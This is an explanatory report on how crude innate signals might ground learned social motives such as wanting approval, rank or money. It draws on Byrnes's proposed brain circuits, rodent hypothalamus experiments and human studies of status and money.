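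Social behaviour may need less innate knowledge than it seems to. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* describes simulated agents that had no built-in social knowledge and grew up in groups. They moved together like flocks or shoals, imprinted, and came to prefer members of their own group. If general learning can produce this preference, finding it in an animal does not show that the genome contains a specific drive for it.

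A simulation that reproduces imprinting is not enough to identify the mechanism in the brain, because different mechanisms can produce similar behavior. The Bateson and Horn model produces imprinting with a built-in link to approach behavior, while the agents of Pak and colleagues produce a weaker version with curiosity alone. Evidence from real chicks, such as the lesion experiments, supports the Bateson and Horn model.

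### The missing simulation of rank

None of these simulations has produced a drive for rank. The agents in the boxes and foraging experiments each lived alone, so there was no rank to learn about. Ullman and colleagues' program learned to tell where people are looking, a skill that could help a child notice who gets the most attention, but the program had no motives. The agents that formed groups learned whom to stay near but did not learn whom to impress.

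*Value Internalization* (2024) is closer to this report's subject because it models how social reward could become a value that the learner holds for itself. This might explain why people take pride in work that nobody sees. But the model assumes social reward, so it does not explain how an innate circuit could recognise approval.

A convincing simulation would need a population of agents whose rank affected how many offspring they had. The signs of rank would have to differ between groups, so that each agent needed to learn them. Selection could then act on reward functions whose only inputs were crude cues, such as being looked at or hearing a warm tone of voice. If the agents came to value rank even when those cues were absent, the cues would have been enough to connect an inherited drive to a learned concept.

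The researchers would also need a comparison population whose only innate reward was food. High-ranking agents would probably eat better, so temporal-difference learning alone would make rank valuable in both populations. To isolate the effect of the other innate signals, the researchers would have to stop rank from bringing food and see whether the original population kept pursuing rank after the comparison population stopped.

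## A proposed brain circuit for wanting to be liked or feared

Steven Byrnes has proposed a circuit in the human brain that might turn crude innate signals into a lasting wish for approval, something these simulations have not done. His essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to solve the grounding problem for social motives. He first published it in 2024 and rewrote its central sections in May 2026.

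Byrnes calls the division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem "rock-solid in my mind", though defenders of innate concepts would dispute it. He is just as sure of the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels "pretty good" about his account of attention and of how the brain reads other people's feelings, but describes his circuits for particular social drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

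### How a predictor learns

The main component is the predictor, a circuit that learns which concepts precede an innate reaction and can then trigger that reaction itself. It has three kinds of connection:

- The context is the activity of many cells in the cortex, which reflects whatever the person is seeing or thinking.
- The output runs to the steering subsystem along a route that the genome specifies.
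- The supervising signal comes back from the steering subsystem and shows whether the innate reaction occurred.

The predictor adjusts its connections to reduce the error, which is the supervising signal minus the output. Byrnes doesn't commit himself to an exact formula, but the simplest rule of this kind is:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(s − y)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of one context cell, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, y is the output, s is the supervising signal, and α is the learning rate, as in temporal-difference learning.

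As in the Bateson and Horn model, the genome only has to provide the connections, and experience selects the useful ones. The output always goes to the same place, so other innate circuits can use it.

### Byrnes's sketch of imprinting

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes tries the idea out on imprinting. He supposes that a gosling has one predictor reserved for its mother, with visual signals as its context. It would work as follows:

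1. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the bird's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like and sets s to 1.
2. The predictor strengthens its connections from whatever visual features are active at the time. With a single feature and α at 0.5, three such moments raise the output from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.
3. When this period ends, the steering subsystem stops sending an error signal, so the connections no longer change.
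4. From then on, the output shows how closely the current view matches the object the gosling saw. The steering subsystem rewards the gosling for being near that object, for looking at it and for planning to reach it.

Unlike the Bateson and Horn model, this sketch has a separate source of training signal, the innate detector. A young bird can imprint on a boot instead of its mother if the boot triggers the detector at the right time. After that, the detector's response to the real mother makes no difference.

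One reader objected that three hours is too short to learn the mother's voice or smell, and that a growing brain may change how it represents her, which would make the old connections useless. Byrnes suggests that the predictor could retrain itself whenever it was already more than 95% sure, but he admits that it might then drift until it responded to noise. Alternatively, imprinting might give way to a preference for familiar geese.

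Experiments on chicks also suggest that learning does not stop completely, because long exposure to a second object could reverse a preference for the first. Byrnes says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply and offers the sketch as practice in thinking about such circuits.

### How the word "spider" comes to cause fear

Byrnes assumes that the human brainstem has a crude spider detector. It responds to a skittering shape by causing arousal, a state of alertness that includes a faster heartbeat. It would also respond to some centipedes, and it would miss a venomous spider that kept still.

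The table shows the update rule applied to a predictor of this arousal. The predictor's context consists of three concepts, all its connections start at 0, and α is 0.3.

| Event | Output | Supervising signal | Spider | Basement | Exercise bike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider on an exercise bike in the basement | 0.00 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| An exercise bike in a gym, no spider | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
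| The basement again, no spider | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A spider in the garden | 0.30 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A spider on a curtain | 0.51 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last three columns give the strength of each connection after the event. The spider concept's connection becomes the strongest because spider is the only concept active whenever the detector responds.

If a friend now says there is a spider on the wall behind you, the word "spider" activates the same concept as seeing one. This raises the predictor's output to 0.66, so an English word alone triggers the arousal that began as an innate reaction to a moving shape.

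A critic argued that the predictor would make people afraid of everything near the first spider, such as an exercise bike. Byrnes accepts that people would become slightly afraid of the bike, but he thinks the fear would usually be too weak to notice and that later encounters with harmless bikes would erase it.

A fear that a word can trigger might never fade, because the predictor causes the fear reaction and is then trained on a supervising signal that shows the reaction occurred. Byrnes's proposal therefore requires the steering subsystem to overrule the predictor at times. In his sketch of a small child's fear of strangers, a stranger frightens the child at first, but the steering subsystem ends the fear if nothing bad happens for long enough. The predictor then learns to predict calm when that person appears.

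The predictor also has to act before the reward signal, as Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025). If only the sight of a spider produced a negative reward, a person could stop the punishment by closing their eyes, and would learn that a spider they can't see is harmless. If the thought of a nearby spider itself produces a negative reward, closing their eyes doesn't stop the punishment.

Byrnes's account differs from conditioned reinforcement mainly in what keeps a learned concept attractive. Under the temporal-difference rule, a token loses its value when it stops leading to food. In Byrnes's account, the thought of being admired can produce a reward signal directly, so it could stay attractive without leading to anything else.

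### Detecting people and controlling attention

Byrnes next assumes that people have innate detectors that respond to other people's faces, voices, touch and way of walking. These detectors all trigger what he calls the social attention reflex, a very brief, involuntary shift of attention towards the person. A predictor learns to trigger the same reflex, so it can also occur when someone thinks about an absent friend.

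Involuntary attention changes what the predictors learn from. Someone who is daydreaming about a holiday when a spider appears could learn to fear the holiday. The spider detector prevents this by pulling the person's eyes and thoughts towards the spider, so that the spider concept is active when the supervising signal arrives.

The steering subsystem may also be able to turn a predictor's learning rate up or down. Byrnes applies this to a predictor whose context is the person's concepts of bodily feelings, such as "tense" or "pleased". Its supervising signal is the person's actual state, and it learns only when the person is paying attention to their body.

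He illustrates the need for this restriction with a reader absorbed in a novel whose hero is furious. The reader's concept of rage is active, but the reader is only mildly angry or not angry at all. If the predictor kept learning while the person was reading, it would start to lose the connection between the concept of rage and actual rage.

### The echo of another person's feeling

The social attention reflex and this restricted predictor could together let the steering subsystem detect how another person feels. The thoughts "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" share the concept of juggling, and Byrnes argues that "I am happy" and "you are happy" similarly share the concept of happiness. A predictor that has learned to respond to "I am happy" will also respond to "you are happy", but more weakly.

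Byrnes calls this response a transient empathetic simulation. It is a brief, involuntary echo of what the other person seems to feel, and it would arise as follows:

1. A child's cortex groups its own pleasant bodily states into a concept of pleasure.
2. The child notices that it smiles when it is pleased, and that pleasure goes with presents and jokes.
3. A predictor learns that the concept of pleasure goes with the innate pleasure signal.
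4. When the child looks at someone who is smiling, the social attention reflex briefly takes its attention off its own body. The concept of pleasure can then reflect the other person's state.
5. The predictor responds to the concept, and its output passes through a gate that opens only during the reflex. The steering subsystem therefore receives the signal as the other person's pleasure.

Ordinary learning would soon destroy the echo. Suppose the concept of pleasure connects to the predictor with strength 0.8, and another person's smile activates the concept at half strength. The predictor's output is then 0.4. If the observer feels nothing, the supervising signal is 0, and with α at 0.3 the connection changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.4) × 0.5 = −0.06. After ten such smiles, the connection's strength would be 0.37.

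The observer's own pleasures would rebuild the connection, but the predictor could then learn to use whatever distinguishes "I am happy" from "you are happy". Setting the learning rate to zero during the reflex would prevent both changes.

Empathy in the usual sense takes longer than the echo and often requires some effort. The echo need not lead to kindness, since a rival's happiness can cause envy and an enemy's pain can cause satisfaction.

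It also carries only feelings. The steering subsystem has innate signals for pain, fear and pleasure but no concept of a saxophone, so it can't use the information that a friend is looking at one. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly to what other people feel, but not to what they see or believe.

### From sympathy to a drive to feel liked

Byrnes then needs a circuit that turns the echo into a reward. Roughly, his proposal amounts to:

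reward = a × f × p

- p is the echo, which is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem displeased.
- f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy.
- a is the observer's own arousal at that moment, which reflects how much seems to be at stake.

If a friend is in pain, f is positive and p is negative, so the reward is negative. If an enemy is in pain, both are negative, so the reward is positive. Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit. The formula leaves out some of his views on arousal, such as that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

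Other circuits would have to set f. Byrnes thinks one of them might shift a person towards "friend" if good things tend to happen when that person is around, even if the good thing is only food. He expects f to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like the hypothalamic groups for hunger and fullness.

Byrnes explains how the circuit could make you want to be liked, even though nothing in the formula refers to being liked. He proposes that it responds most strongly when another person looks at you, turns to face you or says "hey", and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. Over the years, most of the large rewards therefore come when someone is pleased while thinking about you. Since a reward signal strengthens the thoughts just before it, you come to want people to be pleased with you in particular.

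In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four groups:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

Approval reward replaces what he used to call the drive to feel liked or admired. He no longer thinks this drive has its own circuit.

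The arousal term is meant to explain why some people's approval matters more than others'. Byrnes used to think we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them, so a boss's approval can matter a lot even to someone who only mildly admires the boss. He gives the example of his nine-year-old son, who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

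Some of this arousal may be innate. Byrnes thinks people react to anyone tall, because a tall person might win a fight. The rest would come from learning who can affect one's life.

### A colleague looks up and smiles

Suppose you take a chart to Maria, a colleague who reviews your work. She looks up from her desk, sees the chart and smiles. On Byrnes's account, the following happens within about a second:

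1. Your brainstem detects a face that has turned towards you, and this triggers the social attention reflex. Your attention moves to Maria and away from your own body.
2. Your cortex recognises Maria and her smile, and works out that she likes the chart. This activates the concept of pleasure that you learned from your own feelings.
3. The predictor for pleasure responds to the concept. The gate is open, so your steering subsystem receives a signal that the other person is pleased.
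4. You get on well with Maria, so f is positive. Her opinion matters to your career, so your arousal is fairly high.
5. A reward signal fires. It strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it, including showing her the chart and the thought that she is impressed.

With a at 0.9, f at 0.8 and p at 0.5, the reward is 0.36. If Maria were a rival with f at −0.8, her pleasure would give a reward of −0.36. The same smile from a stranger in the corridor, with a at 0.2 and f at 0.1, would give only 0.01.

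Your steering subsystem has received signals indicating that someone is present and pleased, how much this person matters, and whether they are a friend. It has no representation of charts, colleagues or careers.

On the way home, you imagine Maria showing the chart to her manager. Thinking of her triggers the reflex again, and you get a smaller reward even though you are alone. Byrnes thinks people may do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that pride largely consists of it. He also uses it to explain why people follow their friends' standards when nobody is watching.

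One reader doubted that approval reward could explain why people punish others for breaking a harmless rule, such as a fashion. The reader argued that punishing someone wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of loyalty to the rule, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary conflicts. When two sisters who want different dinners get angry with each other, onlookers learn that anger shows what a person values. Anger at a rule-breaker can then impress people who care about the rule.

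### The drive to feel feared

Byrnes proposes a parallel circuit for dominance. It would use the same kind of echo, but of fear or submission instead of pleasure:

1. Someone looks at you and seems afraid.
2. The echo of their fear reaches your steering subsystem while the social attention reflex is active.
3. Your arousal scales the signal, and the result is a positive reward.

The drive has an evolutionary benefit, because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without fighting. Rats submit by rolling onto their backs, and Byrnes suspects that one innate signal underlies both this behaviour and flight. The drive would respond to that signal.

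The circuit could misfire if a bully threatened you and your friend together, because your friend's fear would register as submission to you. Byrnes suggests that the circuit might switch off whenever you are afraid yourself.

He has worked much less on the drive for dominance than on the drive for approval. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he says he has mostly not thought about it much, and suggests that some sociopaths care little for prestige but strongly want dominance. Elsewhere he traces sociopathy to low arousal, which would weaken the reward from approval. But his circuit for dominance also depends on arousal, so low arousal should weaken that drive too. He would need another difference to explain a sociopath who loves to be feared.

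### Social drives in the rodent hypothalamus

Experiments on mice support the idea that small groups of hypothalamic neurons control particular social drives. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters that had shared a cage, housed each alone for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. In all six strains tested, isolation increased the time the mice spent interacting, and longer isolation had a stronger effect.

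The researchers recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when it met its sister. Another group did the opposite. Liu and colleagues then used light to switch the neurons on or off:

- Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. Mice also avoided the place where this happened to them, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant.
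- Silencing the isolation neurons made lonely mice less sociable when they met a companion.
- Activating the reunion neurons made lonely mice less sociable too, as if they had already had enough company, and mice preferred the place where this happened.
- Silencing the reunion neurons had no clear effect, perhaps because the method missed some of them.

The innate signal for company was touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact after three days as mice that had been completely alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced this eagerness, while running through a bare tunnel did not. Contact with the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons and increased it in about 35% of the reunion neurons.

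Like the striped red rod for a gull chick, the cloth tunnel gives a lonely mouse a crude signal that normally comes from another animal, and that signal satisfies the mouse's drive for company. This fits Byrnes's claim that social drives begin with simple innate detectors. The neurons are also in the part of the hypothalamus where he guesses the social attention reflex might be.

But these neurons respond to the presence of another mouse, and the experiment didn't require a mouse to detect how its sister felt. The results therefore support the detectors and the dedicated drive neurons but don't test the echo.

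The circuits for mating are similar. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* (2026) describes a group of neurons in the preoptic area that makes male mice mount females, and even inanimate objects, when researchers activate it. These neurons receive signals from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, where activity differs according to the sex of the other mouse. Lesions of the bed nucleus impair both a male's investigation of a female and mating, while lesions of the preoptic area impair only mating. So the bed nucleus seems to help identify the target, and the preoptic area seems to drive the behaviour.

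In female mice, a particular cell type in the ventromedial hypothalamus is necessary and sufficient for sexual receptivity, according to *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles in the medial preoptic area* (2025). The same study found preoptic neurons that respond when the male ejaculates. Activating them was enough to suppress the female's sexual behaviour.

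Findings like these strengthen Chen and Macosko's argument from cell types by showing what particular types do. Liu and colleagues matched their isolation neurons to one known type in the preoptic area and most of their reunion neurons to another. When they recorded only from neurons with a marker gene for the first type, 67% of those that responded were isolation neurons, about three times the share across the whole area.

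Marblestone similarly suggests in Asterisk that evolution built many specific training signals, each of which teaches part of the cortex what the animal needs to learn. A drive for approval could be another, but nobody has matched a cell type to it.

Some evidence suggests that rats treat friends differently from others. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that this behavior may not involve an echo, since a happy rat might squeak in a particular way that other rats find rewarding. If rats had the spiteful half of his circuit, they should also go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, but he found no clear evidence that they do.

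### Eye contact

Eye contact is important in Byrnes's account because it is when another person is most clearly thinking about you. He believes the human brainstem has a detector for it. He argues that detectors for another animal's attention may be very old, since a mouse should stop hiding and run as soon as a fox turns to look at it.

Newborns prefer direct gaze, but a face detector alone may explain this, so the evidence only partly supports a built-in detector for eye contact. Byrnes's proposal could still work with only a face detector, since he also counts a face turning towards you, even in sunglasses, as a suitable trigger. The detector's location in the superior colliculus is less certain, because the face responses there in adult monkeys seem to depend on the visual cortex.

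Byrnes also uses eye contact to explain why people differ. Someone who hardly notices people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would get most of their social rewards while others were thinking about them, and would come to care more about approval than about sympathy. Many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, and Byrnes suggests that this is why they often care less about being admired while still feeling compassion. He also predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion. He calls this a weak prediction and has not checked it.

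### Unidentified neurons and an untested echo

Nobody has identified the neurons for the social attention reflex, the friend–enemy signal or the gate, and Byrnes can only guess where they are. He lists several candidate regions for the predictor that would produce the echo, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the insula. Human brain scans are little help with the innate parts. The hypothalamus is too small for functional MRI to show easily, as an interview in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Understanding control instinctive behaviour* notes.

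The echo itself is untested. Byrnes's direct evidence for it is his introspective report that he feels proudest of something he has done at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed. But the echo would depend on shifts of attention lasting a fraction of a second, and he warns that such shifts are hard to notice. If introspection can't reliably detect them, his report is weak evidence for the echo.

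The details have also changed several times. *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?* (2024) was an earlier attempt to explain how the brain distinguishes the echo from a person's own feelings, and Byrnes later called it simply wrong. In the May 2026 revision, he corrected what he described as errors and muddled thinking in the sections on attention and the echo. The corrections are to his credit, but the repeated changes show how little the existing evidence constrains the proposal.

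Much of the argument works by elimination. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says he cannot think of any other way to build most social instincts. That argument is only as strong as the list of alternatives, which includes Cannell's proxy matching, Kulveit's bodily signals, and the simpler idea of innate proxies such as a smile or a warm voice. Innate proxies would need no echo.

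Byrnes rejects innate detectors for facial expressions as the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But the system could use voice and touch as well, an objection that also applies to Turner's argument from blindness.

He also argues that if fleeting expressions triggered strong innate reactions, people would quickly learn to notice them, as they notice a poke or a loud noise. This may well be right about expressions that last a fraction of a second, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary smile, which people notice easily.

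The circuit also doesn't easily explain why insults hurt. It detects whether another person seems pleased or displeased, but someone who mocks you may be enjoying it. If Rita counts as a friend, her enjoyment should be rewarding, so her remark should not hurt. The remark could briefly make her count as an enemy, which would turn her pleasure into a negative reward. But then some other circuit would have to recognise the insult to change f, and Byrnes has not explained in detail how f is set.

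Even if the echo exists, it may feed more than one circuit. Byrnes acknowledges in *Social drives 1* that sympathy and approval need not share a circuit, and that there could have been "two or three or seven different circuits". Deciding whether approval reward amounts to a desire for status also requires evidence from people.

### Recordings and lesions that would count against it

Byrnes suggests first finding the innate face detector, then tracing where its signals go and studying each target in turn. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would make this much easier. Researchers would then have to record from the neurons while animals interact, and then switch them on and off, as in Liu and colleagues' work.

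The most direct test of the echo would be to find a predictor that becomes active when a monkey enjoys juice, then record it while the monkey watches a companion drink. If Byrnes is right, the predictor should show a brief response after the monkey turns to its companion, and the signal should reach the steering subsystem only while the social attention reflex is active. If monkeys worked to get juice for a companion but researchers found no such signal in any candidate region, something other than the echo would have to explain their generosity.

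Another experiment could test the learning rate by repeatedly showing a monkey a happy companion while the monkey itself feels neither good nor bad. The monkey's response to the companion should not weaken, because the predictor should not be learning at those moments. If the response faded as fast as an ordinary learned response, the mechanism that is supposed to preserve it would be missing.

Silencing the neurons behind the social attention reflex should weaken sympathy, spite and the wish for approval together, but leave the animal able to recognise its companions. If sympathy disappeared and the wish for approval survived, Byrnes would be wrong that they share a circuit, although each might still use an echo. The experiment would be difficult in mice because it is hard to say what behaviour would show that one mouse wants another to like it.

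## Why people want rank and money: evidence from human studies

High rank usually brings income, companionship and attention, so it is hard to tell from everyday behavior which of these an ambitious person wants. The most useful human studies separate rank from its benefits, or money from what it can buy.

### Tests for a fundamental motive

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them. This is the same as prestige, and the review leaves out studies of dominance. It also distinguishes status from power, since a supervisor who got his job through a relative may have power but little respect.

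They call a motive fundamental if it passes four tests:

- Satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, not just mood.
- It drives many kinds of behaviour in many settings.
- It does not derive from another motive.
- It appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

The evidence for the first test is broad. Across studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status was one standard deviation higher had well-being about 0.45 standard deviations higher. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that those who felt respected were happier in every region. Much of this evidence is correlational, and happy people may simply earn more respect. Mark Leary's team tested causation more directly by giving volunteers false counts of how many members of their group wanted them as leader. Higher counts raised the volunteers'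 self-esteem, even after the researchers controlled for how accepted they felt, but the effect was only short-term.

In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. Some filing clerks, for example, preferred to be called "data storage specialists". Anderson and colleagues also retell a story about a company where every vice president started with a one-pen desk set. One of them switched to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three pens. Desk sets are too recent for genes to have evolved in response to them, so the vice presidents must have learned to see the pens as a sign of rank.

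The third test matters most for the grounding problem, but Anderson and colleagues apply it to only one rival motive, the need to belong. Status still predicted well-being and self-esteem in every study that controlled for social acceptance. People also protect their status in ways that can make them less liked, such as refusing to ask for help. These findings are good evidence that the desire for status is more than a need to belong.

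But people could want status because it brings influence and better access to scarce resources. Anderson and colleagues say that these rewards would probably make people seek status even without an evolved motive. A conditioned reinforcer could therefore pass all four tests and count as "fundamental" in their sense without being innate, as long as high rank brought benefits in every society.

On the fourth test, Anderson and colleagues found little cross-cultural research, but it suggested that people everywhere seek status by whatever means their society values. When asked how they try to win a supervisor's respect, people in the United States emphasised competence more, and people in Latin America emphasised warmth. Not everyone wants the top position. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group, but only 55% wanted to be at or near the top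 of groups they already belonged to. People tended to choose a lower rank when they thought the group expected it of them.

People also seem to want more respect than others get, not just a lot of it. *Striving for superiority* describes an experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone's status was equal. Byrnes's approval reward does not obviously predict this, because it depends on whether another person seems pleased with you, not on how you compare with others. He could reply that each person gets less attention when the whole group shares the honours.

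### Rank that nobody else can check

If people want rank only for its benefits, they should not care about a rank that they cannot prove to anyone. Tran and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Rank as an inherent incentive*, tested this with 124 students on an English course in Hanoi. The students took a practice test every two weeks and learned their own scores by phone. Tran and Zeckhauser divided them at random into three groups:

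| What the students learned | Average score on the final test |
|---|---|
| Their own scores only | 604 |
| Their scores, and their rank privately by phone | 656 |
| The same, with the ranks also posted publicly | 680 |

The groups had started at about the same level. Students who learned their rank privately had nothing in writing to show a friend or an employer, and employers would look at the final test anyway. They still did much better than the students without a rank. Posting the ranks may have helped a little more, but with so few students the extra 24 points could be due to chance.

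Tran and Zeckhauser conclude that people have an inherent preference for high rank. They say this preference may have evolved or may be conditioned, like the response of Pavlov's dogs to a bell. The students in the experiment had spent years in schools where a high rank probably led to praise. They could also have imagined what their classmates would think, which is enough to produce a reward, according to Byrnes. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people want rank only as a means to something else, but it doesn't distinguish between the other explanations.

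Telling people their rank privately does not always make them work harder. Barankay's *Rank Incentives, Social Tournaments, Feedback, Field Experiment* describes a three-year trial with 1,754 furniture salespeople. According to Tran and Zeckhauser, telling the salespeople their rank made them less productive, and the whole effect came from the men. The men may still have cared about rank, because a person who finds a low rank painful may stop trying.

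People will also pay for recognition. In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler had volunteers play a two-stage game for a risky all-or-nothing prize, and concluded that people value status for itself. Anderson and colleagues report that players in five countries gave up money for a round of applause, though the amount varied by country. Applause is loud and comes from people who are looking at you, so even a crude innate detector might respond to it.

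### Size, posture, voice and gaze

An innate detector for rank would need cues that were much the same in every human society, and size is one possibility. In 2011 Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed infants cartoons of a large block and a small block, each with eyes and a mouth, that got in each other's way. Infants aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large block gave way, as if they had expected it to win, but 8-month-olds did not. A ten-month-old has had time to notice that bigger people usually get their way, so the expectation could be learned.

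In adults, the effect of size on status seems to depend partly on reasoning. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people gave physically strong men more status, partly because they seemed better able to manage a group. People did not draw the same conclusion about larger women, which would be unexpected if they were simply detecting size.

The evidence for posture is stronger. People, including villagers in Fiji, readily associate photographs of pride, which show an expanded chest and a raised head, with words such as "prestigious". When the person in the photograph wore a shirt reading "captain" or "waterboy", the expression of pride or shame affected these associations more than the shirt did. Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto found that judo competitors who had been blind from birth made much the same display after winning as sighted competitors did. They could not have copied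 it by sight, so the display may be innate. But this does not show that people have an innate detector for it, since sighted people could have learned to recognize the display from the many winners and losers they have seen.

When David Puts and colleagues electronically lowered the pitch of men's voices, other men rated the speakers as more dominant, especially physically. A low voice therefore seems to be a better cue for a drive concerned with threats than for one concerned with admiration.

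Size, posture and pitch mostly reveal other people's rank. A drive to gain rank also requires information about how others see you, and being looked at provides some. In an eye-tracking study by Joey Cheng and colleagues, observers looked more at prestigious or dominant members of a group than at the others. Newborns prefer direct gaze, although this may result from how they detect faces. Gaze is therefore the most promising of the four cues for teaching children about their own rank, but it would have to be combined with something like a smile or a warm voice, because people also stare at someone who has embarrassed himself.

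### Eli Tyre's argument from internet forums

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that people want status itself, not just the cues that once accompanied it. The marks of status vary from money to technical skill to military success, but people reliably learn which ones count where they live. Some then pursue them through decades-long careers that our ancestors could not have imagined.

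Tyre contrasts this with male sexual desire. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually still finds her attractive, which suggests that his desire depends on visible features rather than fertility. But many people care a great deal about their reputation on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. We would not expect this if the desire for status also depended on visible features.

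This is good evidence that the adult desire is aimed at a learned concept. It is weaker evidence about how the desire came to be aimed there, because a cue can train a drive and then become unnecessary, as in imprinting. Byrnes gives a similar answer to Tyre. He thinks approval reward starts with people who are physically present and then spreads to situations with a similar meaning, such as praise online. Tyre's essay leaves the mechanism open, so the two accounts are compatible.

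Byrnes disputes that people need a single concept of status. He imagines Bob, who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of becoming a film star. An observer would say Bob wants status both times. But an innate circuit could make each imagined future attractive separately, without anything in Bob's mind connecting the two. In the same way, a caveman could seek out meat and vegetables without a general concept of eating. Tyre replied that people steer towards prestige so consistently, in such varied circumstances, that a single concept connected to their planning seems more likely.

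Behaviour alone will not easily settle this. Suppose Bob learns that people now despise film stars. If he has a concept of status, he will lose interest because film stars no longer have it. If Byrnes is right, Bob will lose interest because the audience he imagines is no longer pleased with him.

Other readers pointed to cases that look like errors. People spend years improving video-game characters, or devote themselves to Taylor Swift or LeBron James, with little benefit to their own position. One reply was that the drive is for human status broadly, including standing among gamers and fans. This explains playing a game with others, but not playing one alone and never mentioning it. Playing alone might instead satisfy curiosity or a wish to master something.

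Devotion to celebrities fits the idea of innate proxies better. Henrich and Gil-White propose that natural selection favoured people who stayed close to admired individuals and copied them. If so, a famous face on a screen could trigger the same behaviour, even though the celebrity doesn't know the fan exists. This would be the same kind of mistake a gull chick makes when it pecks at a striped rod.

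The most serious objection is that "status" may mean whatever people seek. If humans had evolved to want something slightly different, they would have called that status instead. One reader noted that being groomed marks status in some primates, but learning this did not make him want to be groomed. Tyre had raised the same worry in a footnote, asking whether he was drawing the target around where the arrow had landed.

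Another reader separated four claims that the essay seemed to combine:

- People's motives depend on their understanding of the world, not just on immediate sensations.
- People make explicit long-term plans to satisfy these motives.
- All their status-related motives serve a single purpose.
- That purpose matches a definition of status that doesn't depend on what people happen to seek.

The reader thought that Tyre's examples support only the first two of the four claims, which are also true of romance and having children. Anderson and colleagues' definition could help test the fourth claim, because researchers can measure respect and deference by asking a person's peers. Peer ratings predict well-being, so the target is not entirely arbitrary, but this doesn't show that people aim at exactly what the ratings measure.

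### Status as an all-purpose means

Status is useful for almost any goal. A scientist can use a good reputation to get funding, and a parent can use one to get a child into a school. Some of Tyre's readers therefore argued that people would want status even if evolution had not favoured the desire directly, much as Cannell explains the desire for wealth and rank by empowerment. This would explain why the marks of status vary so much, since a person who can plan would work out what earns respect in each place.

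Something wanted only as a means should lose its appeal when it stops being useful or does too much harm. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of killings in Detroit in which Margo Wilson and Martin Daly found that threats to status were the most common trigger of lethal fights between men. Many began over something as trivial as whose turn it was at a pool table. A reputation for toughness may protect a man in a violent neighbourhood, but it doesn't seem worth risking prison or death. People are also more likely to respond violently to an insult when others hear it, so the anger depends on what an audience might think.

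Something useful for many purposes can also become a conditioned reinforcer. Nearly everyone has had years of experience in which respect led to help, invitations or better treatment. The conditioning explanation therefore relies on the usefulness of status, even though usefulness is also a rival explanation for why people want it.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Money needs a different explanation. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, conclude that money is too recent for humans to have evolved an instinct for it. They add that people from societies without money quickly start using it when they move to one that has it.

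"Money as Tool, Money as Drug" (Lea and Webley, 2006) describes two ways in which money could motivate people. As a tool, money is attractive only because it buys other things. As a drug, it produces some of the effect of a natural reward without the benefit that made the reward worth seeking, just as saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. A drug in this sense need not physically resemble the natural reward. An erotic story, for example, arouses a reader who understands the words. Money could likewise affect people through what they know about it.

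The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued that money is a conditioned reinforcer, meaning that it comes to motivate people because they receive it together with many different rewards. A person who has just eaten still wants money, because it has also led to warmth, entertainment and company. Lea and Webley class this account as a drug theory because it doesn't require the person to understand what money can buy.

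People quickly lose interest in a currency that loses its value, as the tool theory predicts. Under the temporal-difference rule, they would lose interest only gradually, through repeated failures to spend it. People don't need those failures because they use what they know about the world to change how they value money, much as rats craving salt went straight to a lever they had previously avoided.

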